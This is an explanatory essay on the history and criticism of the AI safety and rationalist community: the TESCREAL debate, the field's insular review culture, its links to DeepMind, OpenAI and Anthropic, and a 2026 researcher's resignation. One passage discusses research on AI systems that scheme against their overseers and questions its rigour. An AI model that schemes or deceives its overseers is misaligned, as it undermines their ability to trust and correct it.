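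The community began on the Extropians mailing list, so there is little doubt about its link to transhumanism. Transhumanism is also linked to eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. It is much harder to show that Huxley's attitudes passed down through seven movements and now influence what engineers build, because people can accept one of a thinker's ideas and reject another. In a simplified guide to the paper, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views described, and that many people working on AI don't know of the connection.

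Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects to treating the seven philosophies as one bundle, and describes cosmism as nearly a synonym for extropianism. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object on political grounds in an essay they discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They compare the TESCREAL critique to a conspiracy theory because it attributes many different philosophies to one group of Silicon Valley insiders. They write as left-wing futurists who want to correct the faults of these philosophies without giving up on the future.

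The bundle also groups people who are racing to build AGI with people who want to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares now call for a ban on superintelligence, which is closer to Gebru and Torres's recommendation than to any AI company's plans. The eugenics argument may help explain why some technologists find the promise of AGI so attractive, but it does less to explain why others came to fear AGI. That fear has other sources too, and Wang traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable.

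This history doesn't determine whether the argument that AI threatens human survival is sound. Ronald Fisher was a committed eugenicist, but he invented many of the methods scientists use to analyse experiments, and those methods work. People can test the six premises without knowing who first proposed them. Origins matter more for the choices the premises leave open, such as whose values an aligned machine should follow. If a narrow group makes those choices, its prejudices are a good reason for everyone else to examine the choices closely.

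### A closed circle

The other common criticism is about how the community checks its work. An article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, criticizes the funding network and reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has committed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. The criticism is more notable because Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

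Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. They have good reason to, because conferences take at least three months to review a paper, models change faster than that, and overworked reviewers increasingly use chatbots to write their reviews. In 2023 Krueger reported that researchers outside universities gave three other reasons for avoiding conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

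Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming" AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into the animals' signs. They noted that a small, closely connected group of researchers, most of whom already expected dangerous AI soon, wrote most of the papers on scheming. Summerfield and his colleagues take the risk seriously and want stricter experiments.

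In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie also coded the papers alone and had no comparison group, and many ordinary machine learning papers would lack such checks too. The results suggest that outside checking is uncommon in alignment research, but they don't show that it is less common there than in other fields.

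In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made the further complaint that a technical community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action. Insularity may have made the community quick and confident while it was small. Those qualities helped it found a field, but they are less useful for persuading a public unfamiliar with LessWrong.

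### From the forums to the laboratories

Critics often say that the forums created the companies their members now warn about. The documented links between the forums and the companies are strong in some cases and weak in others.

Shane Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Peter Thiel, who had funded the Singularity Institute, and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in the company. The forums' circle therefore helped to fund DeepMind, but it did not necessarily supply the idea. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence under Marcus Hutter, so he had his own reasons to start such a laboratory.

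The evidence that the community influenced OpenAI includes Musk's praise for Bostrom's book and several statements by Altman. In early 2015 Altman recommended the book on his blog and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is well placed to describe his own motives, but he was not neutral, because Yudkowsky was by then attacking his company, and the tweet may have been partly a taunt. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

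Anthropic's clearest link to the community is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that did much to set the field's technical agenda. Its six authors included Paul Christiano, who had attended the Singularity Institute's workshop in 2012, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. These records establish contact, shared interests and funding, but only the founders could say how much any blog post influenced their thinking.

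### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Critics charge that the community persuaded ambitious people to build superintelligence by describing it as all-powerful and possibly near. Its early strategy also tended to encourage them. If the first superintelligence decides everything, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, then anyone who trusts themselves more than their rivals has a reason to hurry. Transformer describes AI companies using that reasoning today when they warn of catastrophe and then say they must build the technology before somebody worse does.

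Career advice may have had a similar effect. A worried graduate who joins an AI company to improve it from the inside may spend years making its models more capable.

But much of the progress in AI did not depend on fear of extinction. In 2012, researchers proved the value of deep learning on image recognition, using chips designed for video games. In 2017, Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, because it wanted better translation. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year later, with so few chips that a university laboratory could have trained it. Once the method was public and profitable, somebody would probably have scaled it up.

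The warnings probably brought some money and talent into AGI research earlier than they would otherwise have arrived, and they influenced which companies took the lead. Nobody has credibly estimated how many months or years this saved. A fair estimate would also include the safety researchers whom the warnings recruited. If the race would have started by 2020 anyway, starting slightly earlier with many more people working on alignment might have been a good trade, unless the laboratories used the extra time only to go faster.

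In 2008, the people arguing that AI threatened human survival depended on donations and had no product to advertise, so the suspicion that companies promote talk of extinction as advertising doesn't explain the early years. It is more plausible for the period after 2022, although such talk frightens legislators as well as customers.

### After Coxon's resignation

The dispute became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026). He had done research there and at OpenAI for three years, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

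Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

Reporters and bloggers then looked into where Coxon's views had come from. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent formative years among rationalists in London. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, the editor Josh Marshall cited that report and called the popular versions of the movement's ideas absurd. He was wary because so many of the people predicting disaster came from the movement, but he added that this does not prove AI is fine.

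Goertzel (2026) went further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, concluding that a long-standing believer had entered the industry and timed his exit as part of an organized media campaign. He wrote that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college that reportedly received money from effective altruist funds, and that a foundation supporting the movement gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022. Goertzel conceded that the exact size of the scholarship, $20,159, was online gossip. The details about Coxon's past fit the Journal's report, but the campaign is Goertzel's inference, and he has argued against this community since 2010 while building AGI himself.

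In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, is just as critical of the rationalists but rejects the idea of a secret society. Duncan describes a social scene whose members fund, employ and vouch for one another, and asks who outside it can check their claims. That explanation needs fewer assumptions than Goertzel's, because people with similar training and friends often say similar things at the same time without anyone organizing it.

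Coxon's resignation reveals less about what he saw in the industry if he was already frightened when he joined, whereas a change of mind would suggest that he had seen something alarming. Hubinger's agreement is not fully independent either, because he used to work at MIRI. But Coxon's past has no bearing on the claims he made that outsiders can check, such as how fast the models are improving and whether the companies put speed ahead of safety.

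Opinion from outside the network is harder to find than it might seem. AI Impacts, which ran the best-known surveys of researchers, began as a project at MIRI, though it invited thousands of people with no connection to the forums to take part. The University College London team, which had no such link to MIRI, reported less concern about extinction.
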